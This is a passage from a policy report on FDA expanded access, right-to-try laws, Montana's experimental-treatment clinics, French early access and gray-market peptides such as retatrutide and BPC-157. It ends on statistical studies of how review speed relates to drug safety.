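| 2021 | 2,409 | 2,391 | 99.3% |
| 2022 | 2,558 | 2,508 | 98.0% |
| 2023 | 2,398 | 2,362 | 98.5% |

The jump in 2020 came with the pandemic. The FDA's biologics center, which handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies, received 6,292 emergency applications for single patients that year, up from 141 in 2019.

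In 2023 the FDA refused 36 expanded access requests: 28 of the 1,549 non-emergency requests for single patients and 8 of the 56 requests to treat groups. It allowed all 793 emergency requests for single patients. The biologics center allowed 93.6 percent of the requests it received, and the drugs center allowed 99.4 percent. These figures are a poor measure of how many patients got a drug, because one group request can cover thousands of people, as the ddI program did.

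The FDA has also made it easier for doctors to request access. Doctors used to fill in the same form that companies use to start a trial, which the FDA estimated took eight hours, or 16 in an emergency. In 2016 the FDA introduced a shorter form for single patients, with an estimated time of 45 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021). Most of the time saved comes from letting the doctor refer to data the company has already filed, with the company's permission.

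In July 2019 the FDA opened Project Facilitate, a help line whose staff guide cancer doctors through expanded access requests. The ASCO Post's *Project Facilitate* reports that the help line received 2,791 applications from June 2020 through December 2023, or about 65 a month. Most oncology applications still come from academic hospitals, and Citeline's *Expanded Access* suggests that many community hospitals may see barriers to the program.

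Single-patient requests seem to have about doubled between the early 2010s and 2023, although the comparison is rough because the counts for the two periods use different methods. RAPS reports that researchers counted 5,394 requests for fiscal years 2010 to 2014 after removing duplicates, or about 1,080 a year. The FDA's tables show 1,911 in 2019 and 2,342 in 2023. Most of the growth came before the help line could have had much effect. The shorter form may explain some of it, as may the larger number of drugs in trials and the publicity around right-to-try.

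### When early-access programs open

The date a program opens is more useful evidence on review time than the approval rate. Puthumana, Miller and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*) searched the federal trial registry for expanded-access programs and found 92 drugs that had a US program before the FDA approved them. The programs started between 1996 and 2017, and half were for cancer drugs.

The median expanded access program opened 10 months before the drug was approved. The drugs took a median of 77.5 months to go from the first application for human testing to approval, including a median FDA review of 7.5 months. Companies opened 28 of the programs more than six months before applying for approval, 24 in the six months before, and 40 in the six months after.

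Those last 40 programs would not have been needed if the FDA had approved each drug on the day the company applied. So for a large minority of organized programs, the only wait patients were avoiding was the FDA's review. This is better evidence that review length leads to circumvention than anything in the AIDS histories, although the circumvention here is lawful and the FDA has agreed to it.

The timing of these programs is weaker evidence of what patients wanted, because companies choose when to open them. In the months around an application, companies have finished their main trials and are preparing to sell the drug. Patients may have been asking for access for years, but Puthumana and colleagues could not count those requests, or the single-patient requests that nobody registered.

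Programs may also be opening closer to approval. The median program opened 13 months before approval for drugs approved before 2011, and eight months before for those approved after 2014. The difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

Because the study included only drugs that the FDA went on to approve, it cannot be used to estimate how many early-access drugs fail. For 90 of the 92 drugs, the approved use was the one for which patients had been getting the drug early. RAPS reported a count that also includes unapproved drugs. Doctors requested 408 different drugs in 2010–14, and the FDA had approved 122 of them, or 30 percent, by September 2015. That share is a minimum, because some of the drugs had been in the data for only about a year and could still be approved.

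### From a lawsuit to a federal law

The Supreme Court's laetrile ruling had left it to Congress to exempt dying patients from drug review, but the Abigail Alliance still went to court first. A father had founded the group after his daughter, a young woman with cancer, tried and failed to get an experimental drug. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, the group argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process protects a patient's choice to take a drug that might save her life, even if nobody yet knows whether it works. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington found no such right for the terminally ill, and in 2008 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

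The campaign moved to the states. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market policy group in Arizona, wrote a model bill that would let patients seek unapproved drugs directly from the company without asking the FDA, and presented it as a matter of individual freedom. *USA Today* backed the idea in an August 2014 editorial that called the FDA's procedures "bureaucratic absurdity". By January 2017, 33 states had passed laws based on the model, and 40 had by spring 2018, Bodie reports. Several experts doubted that these laws would get drugs to patients, partly because federal law still required the FDA's permission.

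One case that helped the campaign involved a refusal by a drug's manufacturer, not by the FDA. In March 2014 Americans heard about Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old who had caught an infection after a bone marrow transplant. His doctors wanted an experimental antiviral drug, which the FDA had the power to allow, but the manufacturer, Chimerix, refused to provide it. Its chief executive argued that the company would have to treat all such patients equally and could not do anything that would slow an approval that would help hundreds or thousands of people. After the publicity, the company reversed its decision.

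President Trump signed the federal Right to Try Act on May 30, 2018. Bodie and FDA's *Right to Try* page set out how it differs from expanded access:

| | Expanded access | Federal right-to-try |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | serious or life-threatening | life-threatening |
| Earliest point | during phase 1 | after phase 1 |
| Drugs already approved for another use | allowed in some cases | excluded |
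| Who must agree | company, FDA and ethics board | company |
| Lawsuits against the company | no special protection | barred |
| What happened to the patient | FDA can weigh it when reviewing the drug | law limits how FDA can use it |

The patient's doctor must certify that the patient has no other options, and the company may not pay the doctor for doing so. A drug does not qualify while the FDA has its trials on hold. The patient must consent in writing, but the act does not specify what the consent must cover.

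Companies have rarely used right-to-try. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, as posted in February 2026, reports 12 drugs and biological products for May 2018 through 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. That is at most 21 products in six and a half years, and fewer if a company supplied the same one in more than one year. Companies have to tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the public summary gives only the number of products, so a single product could in theory have gone to hundreds of people.

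### Individualized treatments and Montana's clinics

Some newer treatments cannot meet the 2018 act's requirement of a completed phase 1 trial. A gene therapy designed for one person's mutation, for example, cannot complete a trial in other patients before that person needs it. Several states have passed laws, which experts call "Right to Try 2.0", to allow these treatments, according to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025). In June 2026 Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona and Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin introduced a federal version that would cover severely debilitating diseases as well as life-threatening ones (Rossmann, 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*).

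Montana has gone further, widening its right-to-try law in 2023 and creating a license in 2025 for clinics that sell experimental treatments. The state House voted the 2025 bill down on its third vote, then revived it and passed it by a single vote. Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) gives the state 90 days to decide on a complete license application and sets a fee of $10,000. Patients do not need a terminal diagnosis.

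Montana's detailed rules took effect on July 25, 2026. According to the state health department's *Notice of Adoption* (Montana DPHHS, 2026), a clinic cannot treat anyone until it has a review board of at least five people, including a Montana doctor, a researcher and an ethicist. The board must meet monthly, approve each treatment plan, and publish a yearly summary of treatments and results. The clinic must report serious harm to the state within five days. Before treatment, each patient signs an agreement that lists the expected costs and the trial phase the treatment has reached, and reprints the state's law on immunity from lawsuits.

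So Montana still requires review, but the decision now belongs to a board that the clinic sets up or hires. Board members cannot have a financial interest in the clinic, but the clinic chooses the board, and one that rejects too many treatments may not be hired again. The board must also document that a treatment meets safety standards at least equal to those of recognized regulators. A treatment with only phase 1 evidence seems unlikely to meet the standard for an approved drug, so boards presumably apply the standard for a trial.

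The first drug was approved by early September 2026, MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reports. The story features Niklas Anzinger, an investor in anti-aging medicine who runs a community in Honduras with a gene therapy clinic. It includes a forecast of at least ten submissions within a year. WKNO's *Montana takes next step to be an experimental health hub* (2026) notes that many experts fear serious harm to health. It is too early for results. Federal law may also restrict access, as it did when states legalized laetrile but sellers could not lawfully ship it across state lines. After the 2018 act passed, some lawyers expected courts to settle conflicts between state and federal law case by case.

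A faster FDA review would probably not take many customers from these clinics. A treatment that has finished only phase 1 is years away from an FDA application, and some anti-aging treatments may never get that far.

### Was the FDA the obstacle?

*The FDA should grant Americans the right to try new cancer treatments* (2026), an opinion piece in The Alpena News, blames the FDA for the trips a 19-year-old from South Carolina makes to London every few months for a cancer treatment invented in the United States. Right-to-try supporters have made this argument for more than a decade, and the records allow a partial test of it.

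The FDA seldom refuses a request for early access, and it usually answers urgent ones the same day. But its approval rate leaves out most requests that companies refuse, because a request normally reaches the FDA only after the company has agreed to supply the drug. Nobody knows how often companies refuse, so we can't compare how much companies and the FDA each limit access. The law requires companies to publish their early access policies, but not the number of requests they receive or turn down.

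The closest thing to a count is a 2019 survey of 29 drug companies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Bodie reports that of the 23 companies that described their policies on their websites, four would not consider requests from individual patients and 19 would, though they would not necessarily grant them. The other six companies had not finished writing their policies.

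Companies have several reasons to refuse that do not depend on how fast the FDA works:

- **Supply.** A company makes only small batches for early trials. It usually builds a larger production line once it is fairly sure of approval, and it cannot predict how many patients will ask.
- **Cost.** It may charge patients only the direct cost of providing the drug, so it cannot recover development costs or make a profit. A small company also has to take staff away from its trials.
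- **Liability.** Patients who are injured might sue.

A fourth reason does involve the FDA, because companies worry that it will hold the deaths of early-access patients against the drug. These patients are often too sick for a trial, and many will get worse or die whatever they take. The FDA said in 2017 that it knew of no case in which side effects reported from expanded access had stopped an approval, and its officials told the GAO that data from the program had helped several drugs win approval. RAPS reported that Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, said reviewers consider how sick these patients are. Some companies told the GAO that the FDA's 2017 guidance was an improvement, while others still had significant concerns. Companies may have reason to worry even if the FDA is fair. When newspapers reported deaths in the ddI access program in 1990, enrollment in the drug's trials dropped,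 according to its manufacturer.

The 2018 act is a rough test of these explanations. It removed the need for FDA permission, shielded companies from lawsuits and restricted the FDA's use of bad outcomes, all together. If those had been the main obstacles, companies should have started supplying many more drugs, but they reported 12 in the first four and a half years. This suggests that supply and cost, which the act did not address, matter more.

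Companies may also not want to bypass the FDA. Of the 19 willing companies in the GAO survey, 13 said they require a regulator to review each request, and six of these named the FDA for requests in the US. A company that hopes to get its drug approved has good reason to involve the agency that will make the decision. No right-to-try law can remove that motive, and the FDA could discourage early access through it without refusing any requests.

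Supporters also reply that the FDA's involvement deters some doctors from applying at all. A doctor facing eight hours of forms might tell the patient that nothing more can be done, and no record would show it. The growth in requests since 2010–14 gives this some support. If the simpler form explained all of that growth, the old paperwork would have deterred about as many requests as were made, but the form more likely explains only part of it. The FDA acknowledged that doctors had difficulty with the process, and the scarcity of applications from community hospitals suggests that some still do. But patients held back only by the FDA's paperwork could have used right-to-try after 2018, and few seem to have done so.

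The records support the complaint better if it refers to the time the FDA takes to approve drugs for general use. Many early-access programs provide drugs during that wait, and faster reviews would shorten these programs or make them unnecessary. Patients who want a drug earlier in its development mostly depend on the company to provide it.

### Paying for early access in France

France has dealt with the cost directly. In 1994 it began granting temporary permits, known as ATUs, for drugs not yet approved. In July 2021 it replaced them with two routes. The first, called early access (*accès précoce*), is for promising drugs whose makers are seeking approval. The second is for individual patients whose drug may never be sold in France. The description that follows covers early access.

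The company applies to the national health authority, which has three months to decide. The disease must be serious, rare or disabling, with no suitable treatment, and the trial results must already strongly suggest that the drug works and is safe. If the authority agrees, public health insurance pays for the drug in full. The company sets its own price at first. If the permanent price it later negotiates with the government is lower, it pays back the difference.

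In return, the company must collect data on how patients fare, under a plan the authority approves, and prescribing doctors must supply the information. An American company running an expanded-access program can at best recover its direct costs, while a French program brings in revenue before approval. The French government bears a cost that companies and patients bear in the US, and it gets evidence on drugs its hospitals are already using.

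## Market data on unapproved drugs: weight-loss injections and peptides

Expanded access and right-to-try leave records because somebody has to request the drug from a company. Far more Americans now skip that request and buy unapproved injections from websites, clinics and pharmacies. No agency counts these buyers. The available figures come from drug companies, journalists, poison centers and one large set of laboratory tests, and most have obvious weaknesses.

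Like insulin, the weight-loss injections are peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They include semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells for weight loss as Wegovy, and tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Zepbound. Both are known as GLP-1 drugs, after a gut hormone they imitate.

The three markets differ in the product's FDA status. Retatrutide, a newer weight-loss drug, is still in Lilly's trials. The FDA has approved semaglutide and tirzepatide, but many people buy unapproved copies. BPC-157, a "wellness" peptide that people take for injuries, has no approval, and no company appears to be seeking it. If people bought unapproved drugs mainly to avoid waiting for approval, we would expect a large market for retatrutide and small ones for the others.

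### Retatrutide

In a phase 3 trial, people taking 12 mg of retatrutide weekly lost an average of 28.3 percent of their body weight in 80 weeks, according to Drug Topics' *Some Providers Prescribe Unapproved Retatrutide for Weight-Loss at Alarming Rate* (2026). People were buying the drug before that result came out, and *Lilly escalates its fight against black market weight-loss shots* (Muller, 2026) traces the demand to a mid-stage trial that suggested the drug might be stronger than anything on the market. By August 2026, Lilly had been warning the public about knockoffs for almost two years.

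Nobody has published a count of users. Drug Topics reports that CBS News found more than 120 websites and more than 50 US clinics selling or promoting the drug. Eli Lilly says in *Lilly calls on online platforms, payment companies and regulators to shut down* (2026) that it has reported more than 14,000 websites, advertisements, posts and listings in over 100 countries. Both figures measure selling, and one seller can post hundreds of advertisements. Lilly also has a reason to make the market look big, because it wants governments to protect a drug with expected sales of more than $5.4 billion a year by 2030.

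*Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy* (Reed, 2026) reports prices as high as $600 but gives no dose or quantity for that figure, so it can't be compared with the monthly price of an approved drug.

The safety data are also limited. Drug Topics, again relying on CBS News, reports that US poison centers recorded 265 percent more exposures to retatrutide in the first four months of 2026 than at the end of 2025. Without the raw counts, we can't tell whether cases rose from 20 to 73 or from 200 to 730. If "the end of 2025" was shorter than four months, part of the rise comes from comparing periods of different lengths. CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA* says the agency has also received unverified reports of two deaths that may involve the black-market drug.

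Enforcement has not stopped the sales. Muller reports that the FDA has sent warning letters to at least 16 companies since 2024 and that many of them were still selling on August 11, 2026. Customs officers made a large seizure in 2025, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced the owner of one peptide company to nearly six years in prison. Robbins (2026) reports in *Black market for unapproved weight-loss drug thrives in Georgia* that clinics in the state openly dispense knockoffs and that state regulators have not stopped them.

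On August 12, 2026, Lilly filed six lawsuits against US businesses, including a pharmacy, a medical spa and online sellers. It had already referred more than 200 people and companies to regulators, police and licensing boards. Reed reports that Lilly's earlier demands for sellers to stop had little effect. The suits rely on state law and consumer protection claims. A lawyer told Reed that suing over patents could have opened Lilly's patents to challenge.

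Lilly plans to apply for approval of retatrutide in the first quarter of 2027, so everyone who has bought the drug did so before the FDA had an application to review. Clinics that prescribe it have argued that Lilly's trial results are convincing and that patients should not have to wait for the government. But so far patients have been waiting for Lilly to apply, and even an instant FDA review would not have put the drug on the market before they bought it.

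That will soon change, because someone who first hears of retatrutide just after Lilly applies for approval will be waiting almost entirely for FDA review. Sales figures from before and after the application would be a useful test of whether review time matters, if anyone collected them.

Patients outside trials can lawfully get retatrutide before approval, but only under narrow conditions. In August 2026 Lilly confirmed that it was considering requests for patients who cannot join a trial. A source told STAT that these patients must be adults with treatment-resistant obesity and at least two serious complications from it, according to AJMC's *Lilly Expands Retatrutide Access Amid Doctor Pushback* (2026). Reuters reported stricter criteria, under which the highest approved dose of an existing drug must already have failed. Doctors who applied earlier had waited weeks for a substantive answer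 from the company. Most people who want to lose weight would not qualify under either set of criteria.

### Compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide

Compounding means mixing or altering a drug's ingredients for an individual patient, such as making a liquid for someone who cannot swallow the pill. The FDA does not review compounded drugs before sale, and pharmacies normally may not mass-produce copies of an approved drug unless it is in shortage. Semaglutide and tirzepatide were in shortage until about the start of 2025. Afterward, some pharmacies kept selling versions with added vitamins or adjusted doses, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

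The usual estimate of this market, 1.5 million Americans, comes from Mike Doustdar, Novo Nordisk's chief executive. He told an investor conference in January 2026 that "as many as" 1.5 million patients may be using compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk CEO flags 1.5 million U.S. users* (2026). The estimate has no published method. Novo Nordisk loses sales to compounders, so a large figure helps it explain disappointing results to investors and argue for a crackdown. The libertarian magazine Reason omits his hedge, reporting that Doustdar estimated 1.5 million patients "are currently" using compounders, and adds that the true number may be higher.

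Doustdar also said that Novo and Lilly together have perhaps 10 to 15 million patients, as quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk CEO reflects on 'curse of a leader'*. If both guesses are right, compounders have about one customer for every 7 to 10 patients at the two companies.

Doustdar said that compounded versions cost about $199 a month and that the buyers were patients who could not afford the approved drugs (Daily Tribune, 2026). Reason gives a price of $150 to $200, compared with $299 to $449 for the highest doses of the brand-name drugs when patients pay out of pocket.

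*Evaluation of Research Grade Peptides Marketed Directly to Consumers Reveals Extensive Variability* (Mendias and Awan, 2026) found a much smaller gap. Mendias and Awan gathered prices online and calculated the cost of a full course at the doses used in each drug's main trial. Here "gray market" means vials from sellers who label them as research chemicals. PT-141 is an approved drug for low sexual desire in women.

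| Drug and length of course | Gray market | Compounded by a pharmacy | FDA-approved, cash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide, 68 weeks | $973 | $5,004 | $5,633 |
| Tirzepatide, 72 weeks | $4,561 | $9,512 | $7,882 |
| PT-141, 24 weeks | $122 | $266 | $4,819 |

By these figures, compounded semaglutide costs about $294 for four weeks, and compounded tirzepatide costs more than the approved drug, which would be hard to explain if price drives the market. The method may account for some of the difference, because Mendias and Awan multiplied a price per milligram by the highest trial doses, and many patients probably stay on lower doses or pay a flat monthly fee. Lower costs would better explain why people buy the copies.

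Review time cannot explain these sales, because the FDA had already approved both drugs. Shortages created the market, and price seems to have sustained it, since compounding continued on a large scale after the shortages ended. Some buyers may have returned to the approved drugs when supply recovered, but nobody has comparable counts from before and after to show how many.

PT-141 is an even clearer example of how price can sustain a gray market. Patients can already get an approved version, but it costs about 40 times what gray-market sellers charge, and those sellers still find customers. Retatrutide may therefore still have a black market after approval, unless Lilly prices it low.

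In April 2026 the FDA proposed to restrict the copies by excluding semaglutide and tirzepatide from the list of ingredients that large compounding facilities may use, according to its *Regulatory Policy Information*. People probably buy the copies mainly for their lower price. The agency will not treat a lower price as a clinical need for a compounded drug, according to a machine-written summary of the notice, PRIA's *FDA Snubs Ozempic and Similar Drugs from Key Compounding List*.

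Lilly sued compounding pharmacies and telehealth companies in April 2025, when compounded tirzepatide was selling for as little as $99 a month (Michigan Public, *Eli Lilly sues companies selling alternative versions of its weight loss drug*, 2025). In March 2026 a federal judge let one of Lilly's cases go ahead. A compounding pharmacy has filed an antitrust suit against Lilly and Novo, arguing that they signed exclusive deals with telehealth companies to shut compounders out (Bloomberg Law, *Eli Lilly, Novo Hit With Antitrust Suit From Drug Compounder*, 2026).

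Poison-center data provide little evidence on whether unapproved copies of GLP-1 drugs are more dangerous than the approved drugs. Calls about GLP-1 drugs doubled in Washington state, according to KIRO 7's *GLP-1 poison calls double in Washington as weight-loss drugs surge in popularity* (2026). But that total does not separate approved drugs from copies, and calls would rise with the number of users even if each user's risk stayed the same.

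### BPC-157 and other wellness peptides

Podcasters and influencers promote the peptide BPC-157 for muscle injuries, gut problems and much else. Maxmen (2026) reports in *People Say These Peptides Hurt Them* that studies in mice suggest it helps muscles heal, but that it has not been through the clinical trials required for approval. A 2026 review of its use for injuries found three human studies with 30 people in all, according to Gounder (2026) in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof*.

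BPC-157's supporters have asked for it to be added to the FDA's list of ingredients that pharmacies may compound, which is easier than getting it approved. For that list, the agency weighs what a substance is, whether it is safe and effective, and how pharmacies have used it, but does not require the large trials that a new drug needs.

Gounder says that thousands of Americans take BPC-157 and get nearly all of it from online sellers. Maxmen describes an analysis of millions of health records that found more than 1,000 people who had told a doctor since 2020 that they used it. That is a minimum, because many users presumably never mention it. According to the medical reference service epocrates, peptide hashtags had 230 million views on TikTok by May 2026, though views are a better measure of curiosity than of use.

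There seem to be no published poison-center figures for BPC-157 alone, and Mendias and Awan did not give a price for it. The evidence of harm is mostly personal accounts, which cannot show that the drug was the cause. One man told Maxmen that he had fatigue, anxiety and twitching for months after using a nasal version for three days. An official investigation could not establish the cause in a more serious case either. In 2025 two women needed ventilators after injections that included unnamed peptides at an anti-aging festival in Las Vegas, and Nevada's pharmacy board could not obtain the product for testing, Gounder reports.

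Waiting for approval cannot explain the market for peptides such as BPC-157, because there is no application or trial program to wait for. Buyers want these peptides even though nobody has shown that they work. But the FDA may have pushed some buyers toward unregulated sellers. In 2023 it put BPC-157 and more than a dozen other peptides in a category of ingredients with significant safety risks, which discouraged pharmacies from making them. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers switched.

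### What is in the vials

Mendias and Awan also analyzed laboratory results for 6,441 gray-market samples of 14 peptides, tested between December 2024 and April 2026. Consumers and sellers had sent the samples to a testing company in Texas, which published the results. Mendias and Awan applied two standards. The looser one, meant to approximate the rules for pharmacy compounding, requires 98 percent purity and a dose within 10 percent of the label. The stricter one, closer to the standard for manufactured drugs, requires 99.5 percent purity and a dose within 5 percent.

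| | All 14 peptides | Retatrutide | TB-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the looser standard | 58.4% | 67.8% | 22.5% |
| Met the stricter standard | 28.9% | 47.0% | 7.5% |

TB-500, another wellness peptide, did worst on the looser standard, and one in 10 of its samples contained no TB-500. For BPC-157, the share was 3.5 percent.

Despite these failure rates, the median sample was 99.8 percent pure and held 101.8 percent of the labeled amount. About four-fifths of the samples that failed the looser standard were pure enough but had the wrong dose. GLP-1 patients raise their dose in steps over months, partly to limit side effects, so a vial with far too much of the drug could make them ill.

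The sample is not random. Sellers may send in their best batches and buyers their most suspicious ones, so the true failure rate could be higher or lower. Purity tests also don't measure the risk of infection. Only 243 samples were tested for endotoxin, a bacterial toxin, and 15 percent had a measurable amount. Purer samples were no less likely to contain it. According to Gounder, one vial labeled retatrutide that a CBS reporter bought for $90 contained filler, 13 bacterial colonies and no peptide.

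All these samples came from the gray market. Mendias and Awan did not test drugs from compounding pharmacies, so their results can't show whether the government is right to assume that pharmacies do better.

### The July panel and the October policy

In April 2026 the FDA removed 12 peptides from its safety-risk category, according to Orrick's *FDA Announces Removal of 12 Peptides from Category 2* (2026). It did so because the people who had nominated them for the compounding list had withdrawn the nominations, not because it had changed its mind about the risks. National Law Review warned pharmacies that the removal did not let them start compounding the peptides.

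On July 23 and 24, the FDA asked its outside advisers on compounding about seven of the 12. The agency's scientists recommended against all seven. For BPC-157, they found too little safety information and no evidence that it treats ulcerative colitis, the use they had examined. The panel backed six anyway, with a vote of 8 to 6 on BPC-157. Gounder reports that a few weeks earlier the FDA had added eight members to the panel, six of whom had ties to the wellness industry.

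The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), wanted the agency to write a regulation adding the peptides to the list. Perrone (2026) spoke to six people familiar with the discussions and reports in *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* that FDA officials said their scientists would not support the regulation. HHS then avoided needing the scientists' agreement by announcing on October 28 that it did not intend to act against pharmacies or doctors who compound the six peptides while the FDA works on a formal list.

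Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who says he has used BPC-157, signed HHS's notice, *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026). The notice calls the policy a draft in some places and an interim policy in another. It does not bind HHS or anyone else, and HHS can withdraw it if safety problems emerge.

Pharmacies must have a prescription for each patient, ingredients from an FDA-registered factory, and a laboratory certificate for the raw powder, and they must report serious side effects. FDA staff suggested some of these safeguards. The policy adds no test of the finished vial, where a wrong dose or contamination is most likely to show up. Pharmacies already have to keep a drug's strength within 10 percent of the label, but in 2012 contaminated steroid injections from a licensed pharmacy in Massachusetts sickened 753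 people and killed 64.

The policy may not last or apply everywhere. *5 Things to Know About HHS's Interim Peptide Compounding Policy* (Steinzor, 2026) reports that the Partnership for Safe Medicines, an advocacy group, has petitioned the FDA to disregard the new panel's vote, arguing that the government formed the panel illegally. States license pharmacies, so some may keep their own restrictions.

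### Would legal supply draw buyers away from worse sellers?

Kennedy argues that Americans "are going to be buying these anyway", so the government should give them a better place to buy them. Singer (2026), in *RFK Jr. is right to expand consumer access to peptides*, agrees. If pharmacies can supply peptides, buyers have a better chance of knowing what they are injecting and someone to hold accountable if something goes wrong. Gounder, who opposes the policy, accepts that a licensed pharmacy is safer than a corner store.

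This argument depends on gray-market buyers switching to pharmacies, and prices give some reason to doubt that they would. Pharmacies charged two to five times as much as gray-market sellers for the drugs in the table above, and they also require a prescription. Pharmacies have sold compounded semaglutide for years, yet a gray market for it still exists. Legal supply would probably attract the more cautious buyers, while those who care most about price would stay in the gray market. It would also bring in people who would never have bought an unlabeled vial from a stranger.

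Whether that is a good trade depends on how much of the danger comes from poor preparation and how much from the drugs themselves. Pharmacies can reduce the harm from wrong doses and dirty vials. If BPC-157 itself is harmful, a clean, accurate dose will still do harm, and more people may take it. HHS dismissed part of this worry by describing the FDA reviewers' concerns about TB-500 as "inferential rather than observed", but researchers have to look for a harm before they can observe it. FDA reviewers counted about 80 people who had received BPC-157 in all human studies. If a side effect affects one user in 100, the chance that none of those 80 had it is 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 percent.

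Maxmen warns in KFF Health News that if Kennedy makes peptides easier to get, it may become harder to learn whether they cause the symptoms users describe. One possible reason is that fewer people would join trials. Trials of the AIDS drug ddI filled most slowly when patients might be assigned the older drug, and people who can get BPC-157 from a pharmacy similarly have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo. However, gray-market users are not in trials now, and nobody has to report what happens to them, so even the policy's weak reporting rule could produce more data than exists today. A government can demand much more, as France does in its early-access system.

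Legal compounding could also weaken companies' incentive to pay for trials, because competing pharmacies would erode the temporary monopoly that rewards a company for proving a drug works. Lilly clearly values that protection and has gone to court to have retatrutide classed as a biologic, which would give the drug 12 years of exclusivity and block legal compounding even in a shortage. For BPC-157 the loss may be small, because no company seems to have pursued approval even while the FDA kept pharmacies out of the market. The loss would be larger if HHS extended its policy to promising drugs in development, but the policy does not cover retatrutide, and the FDA says that compounding it is illegal.

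## Statistical studies of review speed and drug safety

A faster FDA review would have helped patients in early-access programs that opened after the company had applied for approval. It might also have let more dangerous drugs onto the market, where many more people would take them. The United States sped up drug review sharply in the 1990s, and researchers have argued ever since about how that affected safety.

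In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 law that slowed drug approval by requiring companies to prove their drugs work. He used earlier market trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and found that the actual number was less than half his prediction. He also looked for a benefit from keeping useless drugs off the market. If companies had sold many such drugs before 1962, doctors should have stopped prescribing them after trying them, but he saw little sign of this. He concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

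That estimate assumes that doctors notice when a drug doesn't work, which is hard to do one patient at a time. It also assumes that the law caused the whole drop, although the number of new drugs had begun falling before 1962. Because the law mainly lengthened development, Peltzman's result is weak evidence about review time.

### Fees and deadlines

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between Congress, the FDA, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees that the FDA would use to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. It promised to review 90 percent of applications on time, within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for the rest. A 1997 law cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months.

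No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the fee program expires unless Congress renews it, and *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) says that an agency that kept missing deadlines risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff. Missing a single deadline mostly harms the agency's reputation. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in once a deadline comes up.

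The fees changed the agency's staffing and funding. Its drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. By fiscal year 2014, companies were paying $760 million a year in fees, covering more than 60 percent of the center's spending on drug review, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014).

The average review time fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–92 to less than 17 months for drugs approved in 1996–2001, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from AHRQ, a federal health research agency. These averages aren't directly comparable with the medians of 10 to 12 months for recent drugs, because a few very slow reviews can raise an average.

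Money and deadlines could affect safety differently. Money for more reviewers lets the FDA do the same checks in less time, while a deadline pushes it to decide whether or not the checks are finished. The 1992 law introduced both together, so comparing drugs from before and after it can't separate their effects.

The FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which began in 2012, gives companies more advice from senior staff during development without imposing a tighter deadline. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) summarizes a study of the program that found shorter late-stage development and no detectable loss of safety. But most of the time saved was in the trials, so the result is only indirect evidence about review.

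### Safety after reviews sped up

The simplest test is to count the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Ernst Berndt and colleagues did this in 2005 and found that the proportion withdrawn was about the same for drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is reassuring, but withdrawals are so rare that the comparison could easily miss a real increase.

Black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, are more common than withdrawals. The study reported in Worst Pills, Best Pills counted the two together. After up to 16 years of follow-up, it found 26.7 such events per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before. The newer drugs may have been more dangerous, or the FDA may have become quicker to add warnings, especially after the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

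In 2008, the economist Mary Olson more directly related each drug's review time to the harm reported afterward. She studied 310 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2001. In their first two years on the market, doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to them, 17,797 of which ended in death. After adjusting for how widely people used each drug, how novel it was, what it treated and other factors, Olson found that a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more reports of serious reactions and 11 percent more reports of deaths.

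The average drug had about 312 serious reports, so a 12 percent increase is about 37 more reports. After Olson accounted for review speed, the fees were only weakly associated with reactions, which suggests that industry money did no separate harm.

Her estimate does not carry over easily to the present, because a whole review now takes only about ten months. Cutting a review from 31 months to 21 may mostly remove time the application spends in a queue, but taking several months off a 10-month review has to cut into the work itself. Reports of adverse reactions also record only a suspicion that the drug caused the reaction, and doctors leave many reactions unreported.

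The effect of review speed is also hard to separate from the kinds of drugs that get fast reviews. The FDA speeds up reviews of novel drugs for serious diseases, and doctors know less about these drugs' side effects. When the FDA approves a drug before other countries do, it also can't learn from patients abroad. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang 2008) took both factors into account for drugs introduced from 1992 to 2002. It found a greater number of serious reactions for more novel drugs, but no significant link between serious reactions and review time. Grabowski and Wang disagreed with Olson despite using similar data from overlapping years, so the 12 percent figure is at best a rough guide.

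### Counting the benefits of speed

Tomas Philipson and colleagues, including Berndt, asked whether faster review had left patients better off overall. In a VoxEU column, they argued that a net benefit would be evidence about whether the FDA had struck the right balance between speed and safety.

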